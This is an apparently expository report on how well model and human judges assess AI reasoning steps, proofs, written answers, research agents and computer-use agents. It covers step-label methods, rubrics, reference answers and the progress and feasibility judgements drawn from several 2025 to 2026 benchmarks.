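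where $k$ of the $n$ continuations succeed. A *soft label* is the fraction $\hat V$ itself. A *hard label* marks the step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

Suppose a customer buys four cups of tea at £3 each and pays with a £20 note, so the correct change is £8. A solution begins "Four cups cost £14", and the program has the model continue it eight times. Twice, the model subtracts 14 from 20 and answers £6. The other six times, it redoes the multiplication, gets £12 and answers £8. The step gets a soft label of 6/8, or 0.75, and a hard label of "correct", although a person would mark it wrong.

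The estimate may be accurate, because this model usually recovers from the mistake. But the estimate measures whether the model can still solve the problem, not whether the step was right.

A correct step can also get a wrong label. If the problem is so hard that the model succeeds from a correct step only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) that all eight continuations will fail and the hard label will be "wrong". A stronger model would make this mistake less often, but it would probably also recover from more of the steps that are wrong.

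### Finding the first error

*ProcessBench* tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there isn't one. In one of its 3,400 cases, the maths problem is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ-\theta)$, which has the wrong sign, to get $\cos(-28^\circ)$. The next step, $\cos(-28^\circ) = \cos 28^\circ$, is true but no longer helps, since the right answer is 152°. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because it is debatable whether such later steps are correct.

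The experts had doctoral-level training and could consult reference solutions, but they still found the task difficult. Each solution went to three experts, or up to five if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on 80.1% of the sound ones but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. *ProcessBench* scores therefore cover only solutions on which experts could agree, which are probably easier to judge than average.

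The benchmark's F1 score differs from the one defined earlier. It is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must locate the error, and its accuracy on correct ones. A judge that marks every solution as flawed therefore scores zero.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used this score to compare reward models trained on three kinds of step labels. The continuation labels were hard labels based on eight attempts to continue the solution from each step. For the model labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read the same 860,000 solutions and marked each step. The human labels came from Lightman and colleagues and covered about 264,000 samples after overlaps with the test were removed.

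| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Continuation labels did best on grade-school problems but far worse than the others on the two hardest collections. This fits the example of the hard problem, where a model that rarely succeeds marks many good steps as wrong. The continuation and model-judge labels cover the same solutions, so comparing them with each other is cleaner than comparing either with the human labels, which came from different solutions. That difference may explain part of the human labels' lead.

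When Zhang and colleagues used the same reward models to choose among eight solutions, the order reversed. The model trained on continuations picked a correct answer 65.9% of the time, the one trained on the model judge's labels 65.3% and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. These differences are small, and a majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. But a developer who looked only at this test would have concluded that continuations gave the best labels, even though the model trained on them was the worst at locating errors.

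Part of the reason is that the second test checks only the answer. A reward model gets no credit for correctly rejecting a right answer reached through faulty reasoning, and it may pick a wrong answer instead. On *ProcessBench* solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning, the model trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on an older set of continuation labels.

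Continuation labels can still help filter training data. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the continuation labels and the model judge put the first error in the same place, about 40% of the total. A reward model trained on these did about as well as one trained on all of the model judge's labels.

### General models as step judges

A general language model can also judge steps without special training. In the original *ProcessBench* test, two models from 2024 had average F1 scores of 61.9 (GPT-4o) and 87.9 (o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering). A step's position is a weak clue to where the error lies. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the best guess from position alone was right on about 19 to 23% of flawed solutions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, found the error in 52% of the flawed solutions from GSM8K and 33%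 of those from Omni-MATH.

Steps are hard to judge partly because one can look wrong until a later step uses it. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *GPRM* that a judge misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases when it couldn't see later steps, and in 15.7% when it could see the rest of the solution. Someone overseeing an agent as it works can't see the later steps either. The team's own 14-billion-parameter judge had an average F1 of 75.8 on *ProcessBench*, below o1-mini.

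*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gave more recent general models a harder test. Kong, Wu and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs at university level, and experts marked each as valid or invalid and explained why. The models being tested had to give a verdict on each proof and reasons for it. Another model then compared those reasons with the experts' analysis, and its assessments agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

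| Judge | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs failed | Invalid proofs failed for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, and GPT-5.5 accepted 27%. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller judge had been inconsistent. The scores date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

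Models that were better at writing proofs weren't always better at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 was second to GPT-5.5 at proving the benchmark's undergraduate theorems, but several weaker provers were better at rejecting invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 gave no sound reasons for about a quarter of the invalid proofs it rejected, so counting only its verdicts would credit it with finding errors it hadn't correctly identified.

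To reduce false passes, Kong and colleagues trained their own judge, ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if it passed every time. This works only if the judge very rarely rejects a valid proof. If a judge passed 79% of valid proofs and its runs were independent, only 15% of valid proofs would pass all eight. To reduce such rejections, they added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data as valid examples.

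Judges of proofs also need to know what counts as a wrong step. *ProcessBench* marks only the first error. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses olympiad solutions by leading models, marks every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong. Kong and colleagues separate fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix, because the first error in a proof may be only a slip in notation. Whether a judge's assessment of a proof is scored as correct could therefore depend on which rule is used.

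A strict rule can also make a judge fail good work. *LemmaBench* (2026) had a model mark each step of a proof and accept the proof only if every step passed. The model tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that people would consider insignificant. Small error rates add up under this rule, so a judge that wrongly fails 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, would reject about a third of sound 20-step proofs.

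### What outcomes can reveal about steps

In principle, a learner may not need step labels. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, learning from outcomes requires more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

In their setting, an agent takes $H$ steps and earns a true reward $r^*(s_h,a_h)$ for the action $a_h$ that it takes in state $s_h$. Process supervision reveals every reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the total, $R=\sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h,a_h)$. The learner has $n$ recorded runs and a set $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions, and it picks the candidate $\hat r$ whose totals fit the recorded ones best. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total for a policy $\pi$, meaning a way of choosing actions, and let $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ be the total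 that $\hat r$ predicts. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". $C(\pi)$ measures how well the data cover the policy $\pi$. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ visits the pair to how often the policy that produced the data does.

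Totals can be enough for a learner to find the best solution. Suppose every solution has an opening, A or B, followed by an ending, C or D, and an ending is worth the same after either opening. The totals are 1.0 for A then C, 0.8 for A then D, 0.6 for B then C and 0.4 for B then D. A must therefore be worth 0.4 more than B, and C must be worth 0.2 more than D. These totals don't determine whether A is worth 0.6 and C 0.4, or A 0.8 and C 0.2, but A followed by C is the best choice in either case.

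The example also shows that the theorem bounds only the error in a policy's expected total reward. The rewards for individual steps may still be wrong in ways that cancel out, so a reward model could be good enough for choosing a policy but poor at finding the first error in a solution.

In theory, learning from outcomes requires moderately more data. If the number of steps doubles, with everything else equal, the learner needs eight times as much data to keep the bound the same. A cruder analysis would use the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of producing an entire run. If the new policy were twice as likely as the other to take each of ten steps, that ratio would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

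This saving depends on different runs passing through the same states. When a language model writes text, the state is usually everything written so far, so the final state contains the entire solution. In discussing training on pairs of responses, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage by step is then essentially the same as coverage by whole solution. The theorem also assumes that $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward function and that the data were collected in advance. For a learner that explores while it learns, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies problems that are easy with step rewards but not with outcomes alone.

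The most important assumption for a judge is that the recorded total is correct. An answer check can supply a correct total if the aim is a right answer. But if the aim is sound reasoning, the check gives the pupil's 16/64 full marks, and more data of the same kind will only teach the learner that mistake more precisely. The theorem compares the two kinds of feedback when both are accurate. Human step labels can also be wrong, so the theorem doesn't show that they are better or which kind of feedback is more reliable in practice.

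Jia and colleagues also studied how to turn continuation estimates into rewards. They proved that rewarding each step by its *advantage*, the chance of success after the step ($Q^{\mu}$) minus the chance before it ($V^{\mu}$), leads to the same best policy as the true reward. Rewarding each step by $Q^{\mu}$ alone may lead to a different policy.

Suppose a model always opens with a safe method that succeeds 90% of the time. Another opening always succeeds if the right second step follows, but the model misses that step so often that it would succeed only 50% of the time. If each step is rewarded by $Q^{\mu}$, the chance of success after that step, the safe route scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 over two steps and the better route scores 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so the learner would choose the safe one. If each step is rewarded by its advantage, the change it makes in the chance of success, the safe route scores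 0 and the better route scores (0.5 − 0.9) + (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.1. A program that rewards steps by how often continuations from them succeed should therefore reward the change in the chance of success instead of its level.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also reach the right result through faulty reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of responses to requests about general topics, code, science and other subjects. Experts had chosen the better response in each pair and explained why. Wang and colleagues split each explanation into separate reasons, then asked 19 models to choose the better response and give their main reasons. They measured the share of the experts' reasons that each model also gave, which they call *rationale consistency*.

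Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one pair, the user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models correctly preferred the second response. The expert faulted the first response partly for exceeding the limit and leaving out the product's name, and o3 noticed both problems. o3-mini praised the second response for its emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading, without checking the length.

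Even the best models had a rationale consistency of about 0.4. This score can be low even when a model's reasons are good, because the expert may not have mentioned them and each model could list only a fixed number. A model's stated reasons may also differ from whatever produced its verdict.

Wang and colleagues trained one judge to match only the experts' verdicts and another to match both their verdicts and their reasons. The two earned nearly identical rewards for their verdicts during training, but rationale consistency, which started at 0.25, fell to 0.21 in the first judge and rose to 0.37 in the second. The first judge also praised one response without comparing it with the other more often, a flaw found in 18% of its reasons before training and 62% afterwards.

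Checking the second judge's reasons during training also made its verdicts more accurate on new material. Its 14-billion-parameter version averaged 82.9% on two other tests of judges, compared with 76.8% for a judge of the same size trained only on verdicts.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Uesato and colleagues that a reward model trained only on answers learned to recognise correct steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that rewarding correct verdicts can improve a judge's checking of steps, provided that the outcome depends on the steps and the judge has to reason about them to predict it. Preference judgements may often fail the second condition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that models often chose the better of two responses while giving a flawed critique, even though right answers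 with invalid reasoning were very rare in its mathematics test. A guess at a whole-number answer is almost always wrong, but a guess at the better of two responses is right half the time, so training on verdicts alone rewards many judgements made without checking.

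## Written answers judged with no rubric, a guessed rubric or a human rubric

Most requests to a language model have no answer key. If someone asks for an explanation of blockchain that their grandparents could follow, a judge has to work out what a good answer needs to do, such as avoid jargon. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the source of these criteria matters. They had the same model judges compare the same pairs of answers with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote itself, and with a rubric written by people.

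### Pairs in which the worse answer often looks better

The 1,147 pairs come from existing collections, and human preferences serve as the ground truth. Just under half concern code, science or mathematics, and most of the rest are general chat. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs that were difficult in at least one of three ways. A pair qualified if the request had several requirements, including unstated ones; if the worse answer was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least 1.5 times as long as the better one; or if the pair involved faulty reasoning that a final answer could hide. They used model judges to help find pairs of the third kind.

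Annotators wrote each rubric from the request alone, without seeing either answer. A rubric has two to ten yes-or-no questions, usually four to six, and covers implied requirements as well as stated ones. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request doesn't mention them. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on.

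The judge receives these criteria explicitly, but the annotators had to infer them, as did whoever wrote BEHAVIOR's definition of a tidy bedroom. The experiment therefore compares a model's guess about what the user wants with people's guess.

### The same judges with three sources of criteria

Judges had to pick the better answer in each pair, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
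|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

With no rubric, two judges picked the worse answer more than half the time, probably because they favoured longer, more polished answers. Writing a rubric first helped DeepSeek-v3.2 by 19 points and the other judges by only 2 to 7. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, did better with a human rubric than Gemini-3-Pro did with its own.

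The difference was largest on safety. Gemini-3-Flash picked the preferred answer in 25% of safety pairs with rubrics written by one method, and in 91% with the human rubrics. The preferred answer to a harmful request may be a refusal, and a refusal fails a rubric that lists what the user asked for.

People also judge poorly with guessed rubrics. On a random sample of 100 pairs, human raters were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini scored 83% and 54%. Nobody judged these pairs without a rubric, so the comparison doesn't show whether Gemini's rubrics misled the raters or just failed to help them.

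### What the guessed rubrics leave out

Zhang and colleagues also compared the guessed rubrics with the human ones item by item. Two items matched only if they checked the same requirement at a similar level of detail. Five methods of writing rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of their items matched no human criterion. One method wrote about 15 items per request, but only about four matched a human criterion. The method that recovered the most starts from broad criteria chosen by people.

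An unmatched item could still be good, since the reviewer may have discarded reasonable criteria that only one annotator thought of. A model did the matching, and it agreed with people on only 79% of a sample of 200 items.

Writing more rubrics for the same request didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics made little difference. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two items from each human rubric and 85.3% with eight. Pooling worked well for the viewers of Ying and colleagues' animations, but it can't add a requirement that a model consistently leaves out.

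In one pair, the user wanted Java code to convert database queries written in SQL into the format used by MongoDB, a different kind of database, and "to handle all the cases". The annotators considered handling every case unrealistic. Their rubric required an answer to say so, define which queries it supported and provide code for those. The model-written rubric required the code to handle all the cases and added requirements that the user hadn't mentioned, such as using a particular software library.

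One answer offered a partial converter and claimed that it handled everything. The other explained that handling everything was infeasible and proposed a converter for a limited set of queries. The second answer is better under the human rubric, but the judge using the guessed rubric rejected it as incomplete and accepted the first. This was an inference error, and using that judge to select answers would favour false claims of completeness.

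Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The guessed rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that had assumed 3%.

### Requirements noted and then traded away

Even with human rubrics, the best judges were wrong on about 15% of pairs. One rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets in a game or simulation. One judge wrote that the second answer lacked this but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. The judge made an application error by treating a requirement as one merit to weigh against others.

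The rubric contributed to other mistakes. In one pair, both answers failed to name a real NFL quarterback, which the rubric required. The judge counted the remaining items and chose the answer that met four out of five, although the rubric did not specify that the items were equally important. In another pair, both answers met every item, so the judge added its own criterion to break the tie.

With the same rubrics, human raters got 8% of the sampled pairs wrong and Gemini got 17% wrong, so people might have avoided roughly half of Gemini's errors. But people also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) collected two sets of human labels for rubric items, mostly on agents' work, after removing items that were ambiguous or impossible to check. The two sets matched on 90.4% of items.

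### How much of the gap comes from the test

Human rubrics would probably help less on ordinary pairs of answers. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B without a rubric was right 55.2% of the time on *RubricBench* but averaged 87.0% on three other tests of preference judgements, so a human rubric could raise that average by at most 13 points. When the model wrote its own rubrics, its average on those tests fell to 78.5%.

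The figures for judges without human rubrics also depend on the set-up. In the original experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 6.5 points higher with a rubric it wrote itself than without one. When Sun and colleagues reran the test, it scored 4.3 points lower with its own rubric (51.8%) than without one (56.1%). The result with human rubrics changed less, with GPT-OSS-120B scoring 84.7% in the original and 83.1% in the rerun.

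Human rubrics might also contain information about the human preferences used as ground truth. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined rubrics from two other benchmarks and found that their text alone may help predict a judge's verdicts. This is less of a concern here because the same rubric applies to both answers, and its wording alone can't show which one people preferred.

A rubric could still state the correct result of a science problem, acting as an answer key. Sun and colleagues told their models not to put guessed answers in their rubrics, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe no such rule for their annotators. Answer keys can't explain the whole gap, because human rubrics also raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy on general chat from 54% to 82%. But the human rubrics were also prepared with more care. Two people drafted each one, a third merged the drafts, and the team tested rubrics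 on further answers to check that they separated good answers from bad. The experiment therefore compares carefully checked human guesses with a model's quick ones.

### Criteria learned from earlier preferences

A model can do much better if it learns from examples of what people preferred. Sun and colleagues argue that models write rubrics with general criteria for good answers, such as clarity and completeness, when a judge needs criteria that separate two similar answers. They had a model propose what made the preferred answer better in about 36,600 pairs with known preferences, which produced a bank of about a thousand criteria. For a new request, a small neural network selects six of these criteria without seeing the answers.

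The judge then compares answers $a$ and $b$ on each criterion. If $\alpha_i(x)$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to request $x$, $w_i$ is its general importance and $z_i$ is the result of the comparison, the total score is

$$F(x,a,b)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,a,b),$$

and the judge prefers $a$ if $F$ is positive. The comparison $z_i$ is 1 if only $a$ meets the criterion, −1 if only $b$ does and 0 otherwise, plus or minus 0.25 for whichever answer the judge considers better on it.

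Suppose a user wants a brief email. Answer $a$ keeps to the request but leaves out some background, while $b$ includes the background but adds unwanted material. The value of $z$ is 1.25 for "keeps to the request" and −1.25 for "covers the background". If the criteria have combined weights of 0.6 and 0.2, respectively, then $F = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ and the judge picks $a$. If the weights are equal, $F = 0$.

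Training adjusts the weights so that preferred answers score higher, then adds criteria for pairs that the system still gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on *RubricBench* with these rubrics, 83.1% with the human rubrics and 59.0% with its own. The same rubric bank also worked for other judges, and scores averaged 80.6% across five models.

However, the system may not have learned what each request needs. It scored 81.5% with one selected criterion but only 64.3% with six equally weighted ones. Science and mathematics, together with code, make up almost half of the test. Among more than 45,000 selections, the system chose criteria specific to science and mathematics twice and criteria specific to code 32 times, yet it judged more than 82% of the pairs correctly in both areas. It may have learned mainly what sort of answer people prefer in pairs like these, since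 its training data came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of *RubricBench*'s sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but that wouldn't remove shared habits of the people who chose the preferred answers. On the three other tests, the learned rubrics averaged 87.2%, almost the same as judging with no rubric.

The learned and human rubrics led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, even though they were about equally accurate overall. In one of these pairs, the user wanted a short, polite email reply. The human rubric rewarded completeness, so the judge chose a longer message with unrequested topics, while the learned rubric led it to choose the concise one that people preferred. In another pair, the user wanted help polishing a self-introduction for graduate school. The judge chose a neat list of suggestions when it used the learned rubric.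 It correctly chose the revised text when it used the human rubric, which required the answer to do the rewriting.

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Rubrics* that a judge can be less accurate with a guessed rubric than with none. On RewardBench 2, a general test of preference judgements, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it wrote its own rubrics. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger judge, hardly changed. A model that classified Qwen3-8B's failed judgements most often attributed them to missing criteria (34.2%) or to misaligned and overly rigid ones (24.1%).

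Yue and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to writing the rubric before seeing the answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because *RubricBench*'s annotators didn't see the answers either. Yue and colleagues also point out that a list of separate criteria can't easily express priorities or conditions, such as when accuracy should outweigh following instructions.

Their alternative is a reusable guide for each subject area, with principles for particular situations and a procedure for comparing answers. A model writes several versions from 100 cases with known preferences, and the system keeps the version that performs best on those cases. With these guides, Qwen3-8B reached 70.5% on RewardBench 2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 68.3% to 86.8%. The 100 cases came from the same benchmark as the test cases, so the guides may partly reflect how that benchmark defines a good answer.

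Both methods use known preferences to find the criterion. Making a rubric clearer without them seems to help less. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote existing rubrics without access to human labels. Five model judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people.

### Reference answers

A reference answer gives the judge an example of a correct response rather than a list of criteria. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Experts marked six models' responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one written by a human.

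Every judge agreed more with the experts when it had a human reference. The benefit was greatest on questions that the judge couldn't answer. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference and had to pick the correct response from a pair, its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. These judges date from 2024, so current models could probably answer more of the questions. The experts had the human references when they marked the responses, which may have brought their verdicts closer to those of judges with the same references.

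A wrong reference can be worse than none, because the judge carries this specification error into its verdict. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference that Krumdick and colleagues had deliberately made wrong. In practice, 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

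Even a correct reference answer can mislead a judge if it is only one of many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on good and on bad answers. In a test on 500 pairs, it was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer, partly because correct answers repeated the reference. But for summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference made the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, although this increase could be due to chance under one of the two scoring methods.

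References that omit acceptable answers mainly cause judges to reject correct ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was often weak evidence that it was wrong.

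### Research agents judged with and without rubrics

A research agent searches for information over many steps and then writes a report. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested in *Time to REFLECT* whether judges notice errors in the steps or the report. They took records and reports from real agents and had a model plant one error in each, such as a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. Two annotators checked that the altered version contained the error and the original didn't.

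The judge scored the two versions separately and was right only if the original scored higher. A tie counted as a mistake, so a judge that noticed no difference and scored both the same would be right 0% of the time, not 50%. When judges scored a whole record or report at once, the highest accuracy was 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in using tools and 47.5% for errors in reports.

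Judges did better when they scored one step or passage at a time. The rubrics in this test listed general qualities, such as relevance and factual support, and weren't specific to the user's request.

| Judge, scoring one part at a time | Reasoning, no rubric | Reasoning, rubric | Report, no rubric | Report, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.3% | 21.4% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
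| GPT-5.4 | 56.4% | 55.7% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 55.4% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

The rubrics helped every judge assess reports, perhaps because they listed the kinds of error in the altered versions. Some of the gain may also come from the scoring, because a rubric score averages several ratings and is therefore less likely to tie than a single overall rating.

On reasoning, the rubrics made little difference to the two stronger judges and made the weaker ones worse. To find a faulty step, a judge may have to trace a claim back through earlier searches, and a list of general qualities doesn't specify where to look. *Time to REFLECT* suggests that scoring several qualities at once over a long record overloads weaker judges. But when GPT-5.4 scored the whole record at once, a rubric raised its accuracy on reasoning errors from 22.9% to 37.1%. More detailed criteria don't always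 help. In one test on customer-service agents, even the full specification didn't help the judge.

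## Computer-use agents judged on completion and on progress

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by clicking, typing and scrolling, and may take more than a hundred steps on one task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang and colleagues, September 2026) collected judgements of both completion and progress on the same steps, so the two can be compared directly.

The benchmark has 305 tasks, 2,814 subgoals and 67,264 human labels. In one task, the agent has to produce a quarterly business review with a spreadsheet, a written report and a presentation that includes a chart from the spreadsheet. A language model divided each task into subgoals, and people corrected the lists. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks with clear goals and with subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. Judges therefore know what the agent has to achieve but still have to infer whether a given step helps.

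### Four labels for each step

Annotators label each step's target subgoal, feasibility, progress and completion. A subgoal is feasible if the agent could still achieve it in this environment with suitable actions. Progress requires a visible change towards the subgoal, so a click that does nothing doesn't count, and checking finished work usually doesn't either. Annotators mark completion only on the step that first fully achieves the subgoal.

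The annotation guidelines use the example of a user who wants an agent to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. One attempt might go like this:

| Step | Subgoal targeted | Feasible | Progress | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the presentation | Open the file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selects the last slide | Add a slide at the end | Yes | Yes | No |
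| Clicks "New Slide" | Add a slide at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scrolls up and down to check the slide | Add a slide at the end | Yes | No | No |
| Types the title | Change the title | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks "Save As", which a bug has disabled | Save under a new name | No | No | No |

A judge can confirm most of these labels from the screen. The last row is harder to confirm because the screen shows only that nothing happened. The judge has to decide whether the command is broken or whether the agent could save the file some other way.

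### Close to people on completion, far behind on progress

Wang and colleagues tested three OpenAI models as judges, and GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting did best. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" labels, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. The human scores come from reviewers who labelled the steps before seeing the annotators' labels.

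| Label | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 | 0.99 |
| Feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 | 0.85 |
| Progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 0.87 |
| Completion | 97.6 | 94.3 | 0.94 |

The model was 3 points behind people on completion, 19 behind on progress and 30 behind on feasibility.

A judge is scored on feasibility only for steps where it identified the right subgoal, on progress only where it also got feasibility right, and on completion only where it also got progress right. If it wrongly marks a useless step as both making progress and completing the subgoal, only the first mistake counts. This avoids penalising one misunderstanding several times, but it also removes steps that are probably harder than average from the completion score.

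The judge still did well when scored on every subgoal. It correctly determined whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for people. Agents completed about 65% of subgoals in the annotated runs, so a judge that always answered "completed" would have scored far lower.

Subjectivity, which Wang and colleagues suspect is a cause, can't fully explain the gaps on feasibility and progress, because people scored above 90 on both. Another likely reason is that the people had more detailed instructions, which defined each label and covered awkward cases. The judge was told how to choose the targeted subgoal, but was then simply asked whether that subgoal was feasible, progressing and complete. It wasn't told that checking finished work rarely counts as progress, or that making a substitute for a missing file usually doesn't make a subgoal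 feasible.

The judge therefore had an explicit criterion for each subgoal but had to infer what counted as progress towards it. Some of its mistakes may be inference errors that a fuller prompt would prevent. Nobody tested this, and newer models might also do better with the same prompt.

The judge also read the whole trajectory at once, so unlike a live overseer it could use later steps to assess earlier ones.

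### Why more reasoning made feasibility worse

Reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more with completion than with progress. Between no reasoning and the highest reasoning setting, its score rose from 67.8 to 94.3 on completion and from 69.5 to 74.7 on progress. Its feasibility score fell from 67.5 to 61.9.

The judge was more optimistic at the highest reasoning setting, where it marked the targeted subgoal as infeasible on 5.1% of steps, compared with 9.7% without reasoning. Human annotators marked it as infeasible on 15.3%. Even if every label in that 5.1% were correct, the judge would find only a third of the infeasible cases and have a macro-F1 of about 72. A judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46.

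Wang and colleagues report this pattern but don't establish its cause. One possible cause is that a judge can call a subgoal feasible after thinking of one way to achieve it, but must rule out every way before calling it infeasible. The longer it reasons, the more routes it may find, including some that wouldn't work or that the guidelines don't allow. The effect was smaller in the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra, and the smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had the same feasibility score at both extremes.

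This kind of optimism matters if the judge is meant to stop agents that are wasting effort, because a judge who thinks an infeasible subgoal is still achievable has little reason to intervene. Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, compared with 9.5 for Claude Opus 5.

Progress labels can also reveal waste that completion labels miss. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. However, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to measure how often each agent's steps made progress, and it makes errors on this label. A small difference, such as 86.5% for Opus 5 and 85.5% for Sonnet 5, is therefore weak evidence that one agent works more efficiently than the other.

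### Success, looping and side effects

Some judgements about an agent's steps are easier than judging whether it succeeded. Experts labelled each web agent run in *AgentRewardBench* for success, unnecessary repetition of actions (looping) and unintended side effects. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 18 judges on 292 of these runs. The judges received the goal, the agent's actions, shortened extracts from its reasoning and a text version of the final page, but no screenshots.

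The judges' F1 scores ranged from 50 to 75 for success and from 75 to 90 for looping, but none exceeded 35.3 for side effects. The table shows four of the judges, with counts calculated from their precision and recall. Kev-4B is a small model that returns probabilities without generating text.

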